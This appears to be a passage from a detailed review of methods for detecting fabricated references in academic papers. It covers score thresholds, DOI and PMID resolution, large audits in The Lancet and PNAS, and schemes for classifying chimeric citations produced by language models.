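CiteCheck uses two thresholds to turn its language model's score from 0 to 10 into a label. "Exact" means a correct reference to a real work, "minor" means a real work with some wrong details, and "major" means that no real work matches. Khajavi and colleagues use a score instead of the model's own label so that they can adjust the thresholds without rerunning the model.

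They built a test set from 982 real physics references, of which 85% led to arXiv. They left 356 unchanged and had GPT-4o-mini make small changes to the details of 300 and turn the other 326 into invented papers. To choose the thresholds, they set aside 190 references and tried values from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. That gives 861 possible pairs. They chose the pair with the highest F1, averaged over the three labels in proportion to their frequency:

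| Score | Label |
|---|---|
| 7.25 or more | Exact |
| 1.25 to just under 7.25 | Minor |
| Below 1.25 | Major |

With these thresholds unchanged, CiteCheck correctly labelled 88.9% of the other 792 references, with an F1 of 98.3 for "major", 86.1 for "exact" and 81.7 for "minor". It recognised invented papers easily and had the most difficulty telling acceptable variations from small errors.

The lower threshold doesn't fit the language model's instructions, which reserve scores of 2 and 3 for references that describe a different paper or are heavily corrupted. CiteCheck labels those scores "minor". This probably had little effect on the test, because the invented references had new titles, authors, years and identifiers and would mostly have scored 0 or 1. But a chimeric reference with a real title and invented authors might well score 2 or 3, and "minor" would then understate the problem.

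CiteCheck also has a second model review the label when the candidate came from an arXiv lookup or a web search but its title differs greatly from the reference's. Without this review, accuracy fell to 84.9%. The thresholds alone would have missed these cases, because the first model sometimes gave a high score when only the link was right.

### Setting and moving a threshold

Fellegi and Sunter's method sets thresholds from the error rates the user is willing to accept. The next table applies this to two fields, the first author and the year, using the title-search values from the earlier table. Two fields give four possible patterns.

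| First author | Year | Probability if same work | Probability if different works | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agrees | agrees | 0.855 | 0.004 | 214 |
| agrees | disagrees | 0.095 | 0.016 | 5.9 |
| disagrees | agrees | 0.045 | 0.196 | 0.23 |
| disagrees | disagrees | 0.005 | 0.784 | 0.006 |

Suppose the user tolerates false matches for at most 1% of the pairs that describe different works, and false rejections for at most 1% of the pairs that describe the same work. Starting from the top, the program can accept the first row, which gives a false match rate of 0.4%, but not the second, which would raise the rate to 2%. Starting from the bottom, it can reject the last row, which gives a false rejection rate of 0.5%, but not the third, which would raise the rate to 5%. A person therefore reviews the pairs in the two middle rows. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage*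 (2016) explains that this procedure sends as few pairs as possible to review for given error rates.

If the user tolerates 2% false matches, the program can also accept the second row, which reduces the share of same-work pairs that need review from 14% to 4.5%. A tighter limit would reduce false matches but leave more pairs to review.

Six fabrications passed in AtomGPT's results. Raising the threshold for "verified" from 80 to 85 would change four of them to "partial", along with the constructed reference. The other two fabrications scored 100, so no threshold would catch them. A correct reference to a preprint gets 85 points for its title and authors, but may get almost none for its venue if the database lists the journal version. It would still pass at a threshold of 85 but could fail at 90.

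The best threshold also depends on how common problem references are. In CiteCheck's test set, 64% of the references were wrong. Suppose a checker catches 95% of problem references and flags 5% of sound ones. For every 1,000 references in a set like CiteCheck's, it would raise 608 correct flags and 18 false alarms. In an ordinary collection of 1,000 with 10 problems, it would raise about 10 correct flags and 50 false alarms. A threshold that works well on the first set may produce too many false alarms on the second, so developers should tune it on references like the ones the checker will process.

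### The middle band

Some references score too high to reject and too low to accept. Sun and Peng (2026), in *MagTrace*, ran into this when testing a program that looks up the magnetic properties of materials in the literature. They checked 589 different citations, some with only a title, from the program's answers. For 41 of them (7%), the closest title in the databases was "too similar to reject and too different to accept", and they left these out of the scoring.

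Excluding these citations avoided arbitrary verdicts, but it affected the tested systems unequally. It removed 42 citations from a language model that answered from memory, and none from the same model when it had the results of a literature search. Invented references are also most likely when a model answers from memory. The effect on the model's score can't be known without looking up the 42 citations. If many were invented, the model's citations were worse than its score suggests, but if most were real papers with slightly wrong titles, they may have been better.

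A middle band is therefore most useful if a person checks what falls into it. AtomGPT's checker caught 94 of the 100 fabrications if "partial" counts as a detection, but only 66 if users accept "partial" results. The person also needs to see the separate field scores, which distinguish errors that can produce the same total. A total of 75 could belong to a reference with an exact title, the right journal and only invented authors, or to a correct reference that leaves out a long subtitle.

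References that clearly fail a threshold may still need human review if the verdict has consequences. CiteTracer labeled 34 of the 1,023 sound references in its BibTeX test "hallucinated", and Li and colleagues warn that such mistakes can damage authors' reputations. They recommend checking every flagged reference by hand before an editor acts on it.

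## Identifiers that lead to a different paper

Version 1 of İlter's study accepted any reference whose DOI resolved, and some other published evaluations use a similar rule. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five language models' orthodontic advice, counts a citation as verified when Crossref returns a record for its DOI or PubMed returns one for its PMID. The audit separates failed requests from completed searches that found nothing. But the rule as described doesn't require the record to match the citation, so the record for Emsley's editorial would be enough to verify the constructed reference.

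How much a resolving identifier proves depends on how often a wrong one would also resolve, which differs between DOIs and PMIDs.

### Guessing a DOI and guessing a PMID

Many publishers build their DOIs to a pattern. Walters and Wilder's DOI, 10.1038/s41598-023-41032-5, has the publisher's prefix, a code for *Scientific Reports*, "023" for the year, a five-digit number and a final digit. The Elsevier DOI 10.1016/j.jcms.2025.08.004, from Badalova and Mayr's reference list, instead contains an abbreviated journal name, the year, what appears to be the month, and a short number. A model trained on thousands of such DOIs can get all but the last few characters right and guess the rest.

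A guessed DOI is more likely to resolve if the publisher has used most of the possible endings. Guesses that follow the Elsevier pattern above should resolve fairly often, because a journal that registers 20 articles in a month will probably have used most of the low numbers. Patterns with longer numbers leave more endings unused. One of the fabricated references that GPTZero has published gives the DOI 10.1109/TNNLS.2021.3071234, which fits the journal and year in the reference, but GPTZero labels the DOI fake.

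When a guessed DOI does resolve, it may well lead to another article from the same journal and year. The venue and year then match, so a checker has to rely on the title and authors to tell the works apart. In the constructed reference, the mismatch is visible without a lookup because "s41537" is the code for *Schizophrenia*, but the journal is given as *Scientific Reports*. This is only a hint, since a publisher doesn't have to keep to its pattern.

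PMIDs have no pattern to imitate. Since they run in sequence, the chance that a random number in the range belongs to a record is the number of records divided by the highest number in use. With 40 million records and a highest number of 42 million, the chance is about 95%. These figures are approximate, but even with 38 million records the chance would be about 90%. A model that wrote eight random digits would match a record only about a third of the time, because most eight-digit numbers are above the range. But models are trained on many real PMIDs, so they are likely to stay within it.

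On these figures, the fact that a PMID resolves is almost no evidence that it is correct. A correct PMID practically always resolves and an invented one resolves 95% of the time, so finding a record multiplies the odds that the PMID is correct by only about 1.05. A matching title is much stronger evidence, because a random PMID has roughly a 1 in 40 million chance of leading to the paper that the reference describes. If the title in the record agrees with the title in the reference, the checker has almost certainly identified the right work, provided that the identifier and the title come from separate sources. If software found the identifier by searching for the title, their agreement adds nothing to the result of that search.

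arXiv numbers behave like PMIDs, because they are consecutive within each month. Another of GPTZero's examples has the title of a real paper about web agents, the authors "John Doe and Jane Smith", and the number 2401.00001, which belongs to a different article. A number that ends in 00001 looks like a placeholder, but it is the first one of the month and will nearly always resolve.

### Combining the identifier with a title search

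A checker can reach a much better verdict by looking up the identifier and searching for the title separately. In the table below, a dead identifier is one that no registration agency or database has on record.

| Identifier | Title search finds the work | Title search doesn't find the work |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Real work. Compare the other fields. | Unresolved, or probably fabricated if the databases cover this kind of work well. |
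| Dead | Real work with a wrong or damaged identifier. At least erroneous. | Probably fabricated, if attempts to repair the identifier also fail. |
| Resolves to the described work | Identity confirmed. Compare the other fields. | Real work that the title search missed. Compare the other fields. |
| Resolves to another work | Real work with a misdirected identifier. Erroneous, or chimeric if other parts are invented. | Probably fabricated, unless the identifier is right and the text is wrong. |

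The constructed reference belongs in the last row, because its DOI leads to Emsley's editorial. The two have different authors and journals, and their titles share only the words "ChatGPT" and "and". A title search that tolerates one changed word puts the reference in the left-hand column, while an exact search puts it in the right-hand column, where the verdict is much more serious.

Small differences in the title rule can decide which of the two columns a reference falls in. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accepted a title as a candidate match if it scored at least 0.90 on a measure from Python's standard library. The measure doubles the number of characters in matching blocks and divides by the combined length of the two titles. The constructed title and the real one score 2 × 67 ÷ 149, or 0.899,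 so the constructed reference would count as fabricated by a margin of less than 0.001, unless a manual review corrected the result.

The right side of the third row is possible because a title search can miss the record of a work that has an identifier. The search may have covered only Crossref while the record is in DataCite, or the reference may translate a title that the database has in the original language. This is a good reason for checkers to look up the identifier, even though resolution alone proves little.

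A checker also has to decide what counts as "another work". A DOI may lead to the preprint of the cited article, to the book that contains the cited chapter, or to a correction notice. These are closely related to the cited work, so they shouldn't get the same verdict as a paper on a different subject.

In the bottom right-hand cell, the identifier is sometimes correct even though the rest of the reference is invented. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the ageing brain that the journal *PNAS* retracted in July 2026. The commentary's authors acknowledged that they had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PMIDs into formatted references and had not checked the output. Most of the dozen or more references don't appear in public databases. If the PMIDs were correct, they lead to the papers the authors meant to cite, and the references can be repaired by keeping the PMIDs and replacing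 the text. A checker should therefore show the identifier's record beside the reference, so that someone who knows the paper can tell which part is wrong.

### How often models supply a wrong identifier

In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) measured this for OpenAI's GPT-4o in June 2025. They asked it for six literature reviews, each with at least 20 citations. For each of three mental disorders, one review was a general overview and the other covered digital treatments.

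The six reviews contained 176 citations. The researchers looked for each in Google Scholar, then searched Scopus, PubMed, WorldCat and other sources for any they couldn't find. If a work still seemed not to exist, they checked the relevant journal issue by hand. They used Walters and Wilder's test for whether a work was real.

They classified 35 citations (19.9%) as fabricated. GPT-4o had given DOIs for 33 of these; 21 led to unrelated journal articles and 12 were dead. A checker that only tested whether the DOI resolved would have passed 21 of the 35 fabrications, or 60%.

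Wrong DOIs were also common among the 141 real citations, affecting 51 of the 135 whose DOIs could be compared. Fabricated citations had another 33, so 61% of the 84 wrong DOIs were attached to real works. In this sample, a checker that labeled every reference with a wrong DOI as fabricated would have been wrong about most of them. Linardon and colleagues don't separate the 51 into dead and misdirected DOIs, so we can't tell from their figures whether either kind is a better sign of fabrication.

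The error rate also varied widely by subject. Among real citations in the general review of depression, 6 of 33 DOIs were wrong, compared with 14 of 19 in the general review of body dysmorphic disorder, a much less studied condition. These are small numbers from one output per prompt, and the model is no longer current.

Topaz and colleagues provide a much larger and more recent sample. In April and July 2026, they gave 26 models passages from biomedical papers with one reference removed, and asked for the complete missing reference with a PMID or DOI. The models had no web search. The study then sorted 24,518 responses by title and identifier:

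| Category | Rule | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The title matches a real paper, and at least one identifier leads to it | 7,581 (30.9%) |
| Partial match | The title matches a real paper, but no identifier leads to it | 2,948 (12.0%) |
| Fabricated | The title matches no paper | 13,580 (55.4%) |
| Declined | The model refused to supply a reference | 409 (1.7%) |

Of the 10,529 references with a real title, 28% had no identifier that led to the right paper. One reference combined the title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease with the PMID of an orthodontics paper. Another combined a title about immunotherapy with an identifier for an economics paper. The 28%, labeled "partial match", also includes references whose identifiers were absent or dead, so it is an upper limit on the share with identifiers that led to a different paper.

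When only PMIDs counted as proof, the verifiable share fell from 30.9% to 18.0%. Models may recall PMIDs less reliably than DOIs, but some of the drop probably comes from references that had only a DOI.

References with a wrong or missing identifier were also more likely to have other errors. Verifiable references had the right journal in 97.1% of cases and the right year in 95.8%, compared with 67.7% and 65.0% for partial matches. A correct identifier is much weaker evidence that the rest of the reference is right. Even when an identifier led to the right paper, the author list was correct in only 51.7% of the references that could be assessed. When the list was wrong, the model had usually kept the first author and invented the others, so a reference in the "identity confirmed" cell still needs its full author list checked.

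### Two audits of published references

The same research group used identifiers to look for fabrications in published papers. Its first audit appeared as a research letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026, under the title *Fabricated citations: an audit across 2.5 million biomedical papers*. The papers came from the open-access part of PubMed Central, the National Library of Medicine's full-text archive. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the audit had four main steps:

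1. Retrieve the record for each reference's identifier from PubMed and Crossref.
2. Compare that record with the reference by text similarity.
3. Pass the mismatches through a series of filters to remove false alarms.
4. Search PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the works in the remaining references.

The audit classified a reference as fabricated if no database had the work, and as a reference error if a database had it under a different identifier. It looked for references that belonged in the bottom row of the decision table, then used the title search to choose the column.

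The second audit, *Evaluation of possibly fabricated references in 500,000 science, engineering, and computing papers*, appeared in *PNAS* on 26 October 2026. Columbia Nursing's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) explains that the papers came from OpenAlex and that an automated tool checked every reference with a DOI. The tool classified a reference as fabricated when the cited title wasn't in online databases. Two experts then reviewed a random sample of 400 flagged references and confirmed that 85.8% were fabricated.

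| | *Lancet* audit | *PNAS* audit |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million, biomedical | 500,000, physical sciences, engineering and computing |
| Publication dates | January 2023 to February 2026 | January 2023 to March 2026 |
| References checked | 97.1 million | 21.6 million |
| Classified as fabricated | 4,046 in 2,810 papers | 1,135 in 619 papers |
| Share of checked references | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 19,000 |
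| Estimated precision | 91% | 85.8% |
| Affected papers, 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Affected papers, 2025 | 1 in 458 | 1 in 650 |
| Affected papers, early 2026 | 1 in 277 | 1 in 435 |

Adjusted for precision, the totals are about 3,700 and 970. The counts also depend on a few papers. In the *PNAS* audit, 27 papers had five or more fabricated references each and accounted for more than a third of the total. One paper in the *Lancet* audit had 18 fabricated references among the 30 checked.

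Fabrications this rare are hard to count. If the *Lancet* audit had wrongly flagged one sound reference in 10,000, it would have produced about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the number of fabrications it reported. In an interview (林, 2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*), Topaz called false alarms the project's biggest technical problem and said that the team had used a language model for some of the screening and independent human reviewers to validate the results. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the validation covered 500 records but that considerable detail about the methods was missing (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

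### Innocent causes

An author may mistype a PMID or paste the DOI of the next entry in the list, so a misdirected identifier doesn't prove that a language model wrote the reference. A checker can compare the identifier with the other entries in the bibliography. If it belongs to a neighbouring entry, a copying error is much more likely than an invention.

A DOI that loses characters during extraction normally doesn't resolve, but it can lead to a different paper if the publisher has also registered the shorter string. For example, a DOI that should end in "1234" might lose its last digit and lead to the article whose DOI ends in "123".

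The publisher may also have registered the DOI with Crossref under another article's title, in which case a correct reference will not match Crossref's record. The DOI may still lead to the right web page, so a checker that finds a mismatch should also read the title on that page.

In all these cases, the cited work exists. If at least one of the databases includes it, the title search puts the reference in the left-hand column, and the *Lancet* audit would have classified it as a reference error. So these causes can explain many misdirected identifiers but few of the 4,046 references that the audit counted as fabricated.

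Identifiers added by production software are a more serious problem for the audits. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article argues that few journals ask authors for PMIDs, so publishers or PubMed Central must have added most of them by automatic matching. Matching that is too loose will attach a real paper's identifier to a reference that has no record of its own. The commenter offers no documents to support this, but even Crossref's search with validation returned a wrong match for about 2% of the references that had no record.

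This could affect the audits in two ways. If the reference is invented, the audit is right to call it fabricated, but the misdirected identifier came from the publisher's software and isn't evidence of how the model or author produced the reference. Topaz and colleagues describe the fabrications in the *Lancet* audit as invented titles and authors "paired with identifiers that resolve to unrelated papers". Their experiment confirms that models can produce wrong identifiers on their own, but it can't show how many of the published ones arose that way.

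The other case is a false alarm. Suppose an author correctly cites a local report or an old thesis that is in none of the four databases, and loose matching gives the reference the PMID of an unrelated article. The identifier check and the title search both fail because the record is missing, so the reference is put in the same cell as a fabrication.

Neither audit appears to have been able to rule this out. The *Lancet* audit worked from published papers, in which an identifier looks the same whether the author or the software supplied it. To tell which, the researchers would need to compare the published references with the submitted manuscripts. The human checks limit false alarms but don't reveal where the identifiers came from. The Spider's Web article *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* lists author mistakes and faulty processing of the bibliography among the possible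 explanations for the references that the *PNAS* audit flagged.

The trend is better evidence that something new is happening. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, the *Lancet* audit found a stable rate of about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023 and about 57 by early 2026. If copying slips and matching errors had stayed as common as in 2023, they could explain at most about 7% of the later rate. Their frequency may have changed, because publishers can change their software and the mix of journals in PubMed Central can shift, but such changes alone seem unlikely to produce a fourteenfold increase. Topaz told 林 that the study showed the problem exists but didn't determine its cause, and named paper mills, which sell manuscripts, as another possible contributor.

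### What the audits miss by requiring an identifier

The *Lancet* audit started with 125.6 million references and checked 97.1 million, so it left out about 23%. Practical Neurology lists the exclusion of references without PubMed identifiers among the audit's limitations, while Badalova and Mayr say references needed a DOI or a PMID. Either way, the audit could not count an invented reference with no identifier.

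This exclusion probably removed a disproportionate share of the fabrications. If software adds most of the PMIDs, good matching will find no record for an invented reference and leave it without a PMID. The audit would then include only the invented references that the software had matched by mistake, which would be about one in fifty at the error rate in Crossref's test. The real share is unknown, since some authors supply their own identifiers and publishers use different software, but the true number of fabrications could be many times the number reported. Practical Neurology also notes that the validation estimated the audit's precision and not its recall, so the results don't show how many fabrications the audit missed.

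References with dead identifiers are another gap. The commenter on Retraction Watch's article found a 2025 materials science paper with at least nine apparently invented references, all with plausible DOIs that don't resolve. One lists "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" as its authors. The commenter had searched reference lists for those two names together, and reports finding more than 300 other suspicious articles. The *Lancet* audit couldn't have included this paper because the paper's journal is outside PubMed Central. Even in a paper within the audit's scope, a method that compares each reference with the record behind its identifier can't check a reference whose identifier has no record. The *PNAS* audit covered materials science and DOIs, but it is unclear how it treated dead ones.

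Both audits also define fabrication by the title. GPTZero's "John Doe and Jane Smith" reference has a real title, so under the *Lancet* audit's rule it would count as a reference error, even though its authors are invented and its arXiv number belongs to another paper. The constructed reference would probably get the same label if the title search allowed for the changed word in its title.

Searching for every title in a bibliography doesn't require identifiers. The audit of 111 million references that Badalova and Mayr compare with the *Lancet* study used this method. A title search can't use a misdirected identifier as a clue, and it depends more heavily on parsing and database coverage. A checker for individual bibliographies can use both methods, searching for every title and looking up every identifier listed.

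## Classifying references that mix real and invented elements

After tracing the parts of a reference to their sources, a checker has to classify the reference. This is simple if every part comes from one paper or if no part comes from any, but many bad references fall in between. In *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, a *Nature* feature by Naddaf and Quill (2026), Joe Shockman, head of the reference-checking company Grounded AI, calls these "Frankenstein" citations.

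### Patterns in published references

All the references in the next table appeared in published papers. The first comes from Morley's *The fake citation landscape* and the second from *Testing Our Foundations*, the audit of computing education papers. The others come from Shmatko, Adam and colleagues' *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, the list of 100 references used to test the AtomGPT checker.

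| Published reference | What is right | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gofflot and others, "Functional human beige adipocytes from induced pluripotent stem cells" | Title, journal, volume, pages | The authors belong to another paper |
| Weintrop, Krishnamurthi and Fox, "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be" | Title, conference, DOI | All the authors |
| Paolone and eight others, "A benchmark model for power system stability controls" | Authors, year | Title, publisher, volume, issue, pages |
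| Kingma and Ba, "DeepFM" | Authors, year and conference fit one paper | The title belongs to another paper |
| Hubara and four others, "Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference" | Most of the authors fit one paper | The title belongs to a second paper and the arXiv number to a third |
| Stoian, Milbradt and Mendl, "NP-Hardness of Optimal TensorNetwork Contraction" | Authors | Reworded title, wrong journal and year |
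| Yair Leviathan and two others, "Fast inference from transformers via speculative decoding" | Title, conference, year, one surname | The other authors and Leviathan's first name |

The wrong authors in the first two rows are real people. Gofflot, Chartoire and Vasseur are the first three names on a 2007 paper in *Cell*, in the same order and format, so the whole string probably moved from that paper's reference to this one. Searching for the string finds the *Cell* paper. Weintrop, Krishnamurthi and Fox are prominent in computing education, but they wrote no paper together in 2023, the year in the reference, and searching for their names together finds no matching paper.

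When the authors are real and the title is invented, a title search finds nothing. The nine names and the year in the Paolone reference still match a real 2020 paper, so an author search can find it. A single name helps much less. Another reference on GPTZero's list credits the economist Claudia Goldin with "Occupational choices and the gender wage gap". None of her works has that title, and the journal, volume and pages belong to an unrelated article.

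Even an author can find it hard to recognise a paraphrase of their own title. Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. Naddaf and Quill report that the title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and its DOI didn't lead to the preprint. Cabanac told them he couldn't recognise the reference as his own.

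The wrong first name in the last row of the table probably came from expanding an initial. The real first author is Yaniv Leviathan, and many reference lists would print "Y. Leviathan". A model that had learned only this form could have produced "Yair" when generating a full name.

Some references contain many true details but aren't based on any particular paper. *Nature*'s annotated example, which GPT-4o wrote in Linardon and colleagues' experiment, cites a supposed 2022 article by Schleider, Abel and Weisz on single-session interventions for mental health. The first author has studied such interventions, the co-authors have published with her, and the volume number fits the journal and year. The invented DOI begins like the journal's real ones. The reference is still fully fabricated, because the article does not exist and the true details don't come from any single paper.

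Models can also invent the same reference repeatedly. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a 2026 paper by Spennemann about "Education Governance and Datafication", a non-existent work that models attribute to Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva. Spennemann argues that the reference combines real authors, journals, dates and keywords, and that such combinations are predictable.

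### How often each pattern occurs

In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted GPTZero's 100 references into five categories. Ansari gave each reference a main code for its most noticeable fault and a second code for another fault.

| Category | Meaning | Main code | Second code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | Nothing matches any real work | 66 | 1 |
| Partial attribute corruption | Real and invented details together | 27 | 3 |
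| Identifier hijacking | A real identifier with the details of a different work | 4 | 29 |
| Placeholder hallucination | Unfinished text, such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2 | 4 |
| Semantic hallucination | A plausible title that doesn't exist | 1 | 63 |

These categories overlap too much for the counts to be precise. By definition, a total fabrication shares nothing with any real work, not even an identifier. Yet Ansari codes a reference with a real paper's arXiv number as a total fabrication, with identifier hijacking as the second code. Of the 66 total fabrications, 50 also count as semantic hallucinations, which is unsurprising because invented titles usually sound plausible.

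Ansari's main finding is that all 100 references combined several kinds of fault. This result was almost inevitable because the procedure gave every reference two codes. One person did all the coding, and Ansari acknowledges that the line between total fabrication and partial corruption can be unclear.

The computing education audit found a different mix. Of the 30 hallucinated references, 13 were wholly invented and 17 combined a real title with wrong details. All 17 listed invented or misattributed authors, and seven also listed at least one correct author.

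The two projects looked for different things, which probably explains part of the difference between their results. GPTZero's tool flags references it can't find online, so it should be best at catching wholly invented ones. Nearly half of the audit's candidates came from a search for real titles with the wrong authors. Neither result shows how common chimeric references are among fabrications in general.

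### CiteTracer's twelve codes

Li and colleagues classify references by which field is wrong. Their checker, CiteTracer, uses twelve codes in three classes. Where possible, the examples in the table compare a constructed reference with Walters and Wilder's article.

| Class | Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | R1 | Exact match | Every field as in the record |
| Real | R2 | Acceptable difference in format | "Sci. Rep." for *Scientific Reports* |
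| Real | R3 | Author list shortened with "et al." | "Walters et al." |
| Potential | P1 | Possible variant of an author's name | "Kate" for "Katherine" |
| Potential | P2 | Non-academic source | A blog post |
| Potential | P3 | Minor detail that no source confirms or contradicts | A volume number that no database lists |
| Hallucinated | H1 | Wrong title | "references" for "citations" |
| Hallucinated | H2 | Wrong authors | Chen in place of Wilder |
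| Hallucinated | H3 | Wrong venue | A journal that never published the work |
| Hallucinated | H4 | Wrong year | 2022 for 2023 |
| Hallucinated | H5 | Wrong identifier | Emsley's DOI |
| Hallucinated | H6 | Wrong volume, pages, publisher or location | Volume 12 for volume 13 |

The constructed reference gets five of the six "hallucinated" codes, more than twice the average of 2.24 for the real fabrications that CiteTracer detected. Only H3 doesn't apply, because the journal is correct.

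Comparing the constructed reference with Emsley's editorial also produces five codes. H5 no longer applies because the DOI matches, but H3 now does because the editorial appeared in a different journal. The number of codes therefore can't show which article the reference came from, although a reader would see at once that it was Walters and Wilder's. H1 applies whether one word of the title has changed or the whole title is different, and H2 applies whether one author is missing or the whole list is invented.

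The codes also don't distinguish a chimeric reference from a fully fabricated one, because either can have a wrong title, authors and year. To find out whether the reference is based on a real paper, a user has to look at the candidate record as well.

The same mistake can get either P3 or H6. A false volume number gets H6 if a database lists the true one and P3 if no database lists any, so the code can change when a publisher adds the missing number to its record. A "potential" code doesn't mean that the reference is probably correct, since Li and colleagues made the P3 examples in their benchmark by adding invented details to real references.

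P1 may include some references in which a language model guessed a first name from an initial. GPTZero treats this as a typical language model error. However, CiteTracer's instructions accept "William Zhang" as a possible variant of "Wei Zhang", since some people use an English first name. A guessed name with the right surname and initial could look the same. If nothing else was wrong, CiteTracer would label the reference "potential", which at least refers it to a person.

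### RefChecker's narrower definition

Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, count only failures that affect the identity of the cited work, so they exclude differences in year or venue, changes in publication status and small variations in names. Their tool, RefChecker, reports a likely hallucination if the work doesn't exist or if its author list is substantially wrong. It searches several bibliographic sources, then checks unresolved references with a web search.

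Under this definition, the wrong year and volume in the constructed reference don't count, and neither does the DOI by itself. The changed title word shouldn't matter either, because the work clearly exists. The classification therefore depends on whether one wrong author out of two is a substantial mismatch. The "Programming Is Hard" reference clearly qualifies because all its authors are wrong, even though its title and DOI are correct.

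Russinovich and colleagues applied RefChecker to accepted papers from three machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and from USENIX Security, a computer security conference. Usually fewer than 1% of the references at a conference were likely hallucinations. But bibliographies are long, and in 2025 roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two likely hallucinated references. Some papers had five or more, and a few of the affected papers had won awards. The share of references that were likely hallucinations rose at several of the conferences after the release of ChatGPT.

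GPTZero scanned 4,841 NeurIPS 2025 papers and listed only 53 of them (1.1%), although its definition is broader than RefChecker's. The list is limited to 100 references that people had confirmed, but Shmatko and colleagues say they found hundreds. RefChecker's figure is for likely hallucinations, so the two rates differ in how much the references were checked as well as in what they count.

CiteTracer's codes are more useful to an author or copy editor, who needs to know which field to correct. RefChecker's definition is better for measuring how many references misidentify a work, because it excludes ordinary mistakes in years and page numbers, which would otherwise dominate the count. That definition would be a poor guide for correcting a bibliography, since a reference can pass with the wrong journal, volume and year.

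### Ordinary errors in human-made references

Any classification has to allow for how often people get references wrong. Abbonato gives a range of 25% to 54% of references with errors, taken from studies published in 2000 and 2008, so language models can't have caused those errors. In Linardon and colleagues' experiment, 45% of the real works that GPT-4o cited had an error in the reference, which is within the human range. The studies may have counted errors differently, but an error is a poor sign of whether a person or a language model wrote the reference.

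The computing education audit shows what happens when people examine the suspicious cases. The researchers took 113,588 references from papers published between 2021 and April 2026 and matched 39,620 of them to records in the digital library of the ACM, a computing society. An automatic comparison flagged 1,278 of the matched references because their authors differed too much from the record. After removing cases where the program had matched the wrong work, two coders classified the remaining 828:

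| Finding | References |
|---|---|
| Fault in the ACM's reference data, with a correct reference in the PDF | 229 |
| Added, missing, reordered or possibly invented authors | 225 |
| Acceptable variant | 188 |
| Working group, task force or similar report, which people cite in many ways | 150 |
| Typing mistake or other apparent human error | 22 |
| Unusual substitute for "et al." | 14 |

The largest group came from errors in the ACM's data, not from the papers' authors. The data had often dropped "et al." or altered the author list, and in one paper it split the surname "Chesñevar" in two.

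Even among the 225 references with author problems, most omitted real authors rather than adding invented ones. One reference to a paper by Krueger, Huang, Liu, Santander, Weimer and Leach left out Huang and Liu. It would count as "hallucinated" under CiteTracer's rules. The audit adapted CiteTracer's codes, including H for author problems, but treated missing authors more leniently.

The researchers checked for hallucinations among these 225 references and 239 others that appeared to cite computing education venues but had titles that Semantic Scholar couldn't match. Repeated manual searches confirmed that 30 of the 464 references (6.5%), in 14 papers, were hallucinated. At least 195 of the 225 references with author problems therefore didn't meet the audit's definition of a hallucination.

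All 30 were in papers from 2025 and 2026. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, a large computing education conference, the number rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of the papers had at least one. The true totals are probably higher, because the audit didn't search for unmatched works outside computing education and required clear proof that information was false.

### Where an error becomes a chimera

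The definitions of erroneous and chimeric references overlap. For example, the reference with Gofflot's author list clearly identifies one paper in *Diabetes*, but that list comes from another paper. The next table shows how three possible tests would separate the two categories.

| Reference | Can a reader find one source? | Title and authors | Could a person easily have made the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
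| Kramer and Boelk, with the wrong journal | Yes | Both right | Yes |
| Krueger and others, with two authors missing | Yes | Title right, authors incomplete | Yes |
| Constructed reference | Yes | Title nearly right, one of two authors wrong | Yes for the year and DOI, probably not for Chen |
| "Programming Is Hard" | Yes | Title right, all authors wrong | Probably not |
| Kingma and Ba, "DeepFM" | There are two | From different papers | Yes, by editing a copied entry |
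| Azabou and others, "Mineclip" | Only with help from the authors | Title wrong, first author right | Probably not |

For someone who has to repair a reference, the most practical test is whether it leads to a single source. A reader can correct "Programming Is Hard" in a minute from its title and DOI. But if the reference is therefore classed as merely erroneous, the label obscures that it credits three people with a paper they didn't write. Morley points out that the real authors also lose credit.

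How a reference is classified also depends on what the checker knows. GPTZero found no match for the title or author list of "Mineclip: Multimodal neural exploration of clip latents", and its arXiv number led to an unrelated paper. Ansari coded it as a total fabrication. The researchers who had cited it then told GPTZero that they had meant "Mine your own view", a real paper with the same first author, Mehdi Azabou. The two titles share little more than their first four letters, so a database search would probably not connect them.

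Counting wrong identity fields is easier to automate. If the title and authors are both right, the reference is erroneous. If only one is right, it is chimeric, and if both are wrong, it is probably fabricated. This rule gives sensible results for Kramer and Boelk's article, which a published reference assigned to the wrong journal, and for "Programming Is Hard".

References are hard to classify when a field is only partly wrong. One reference in GPTZero's list, to the paper "MuSR", leaves out two of the paper's authors and adds Kyle Richardson, who didn't write it. Another names the correct first author, K. A. Sankararaman, followed by four invented ones. A program needs a threshold for how many wrong names make an author list wrong. A reference with two wrong fields can still have a real source, as the "Mineclip" reference does.

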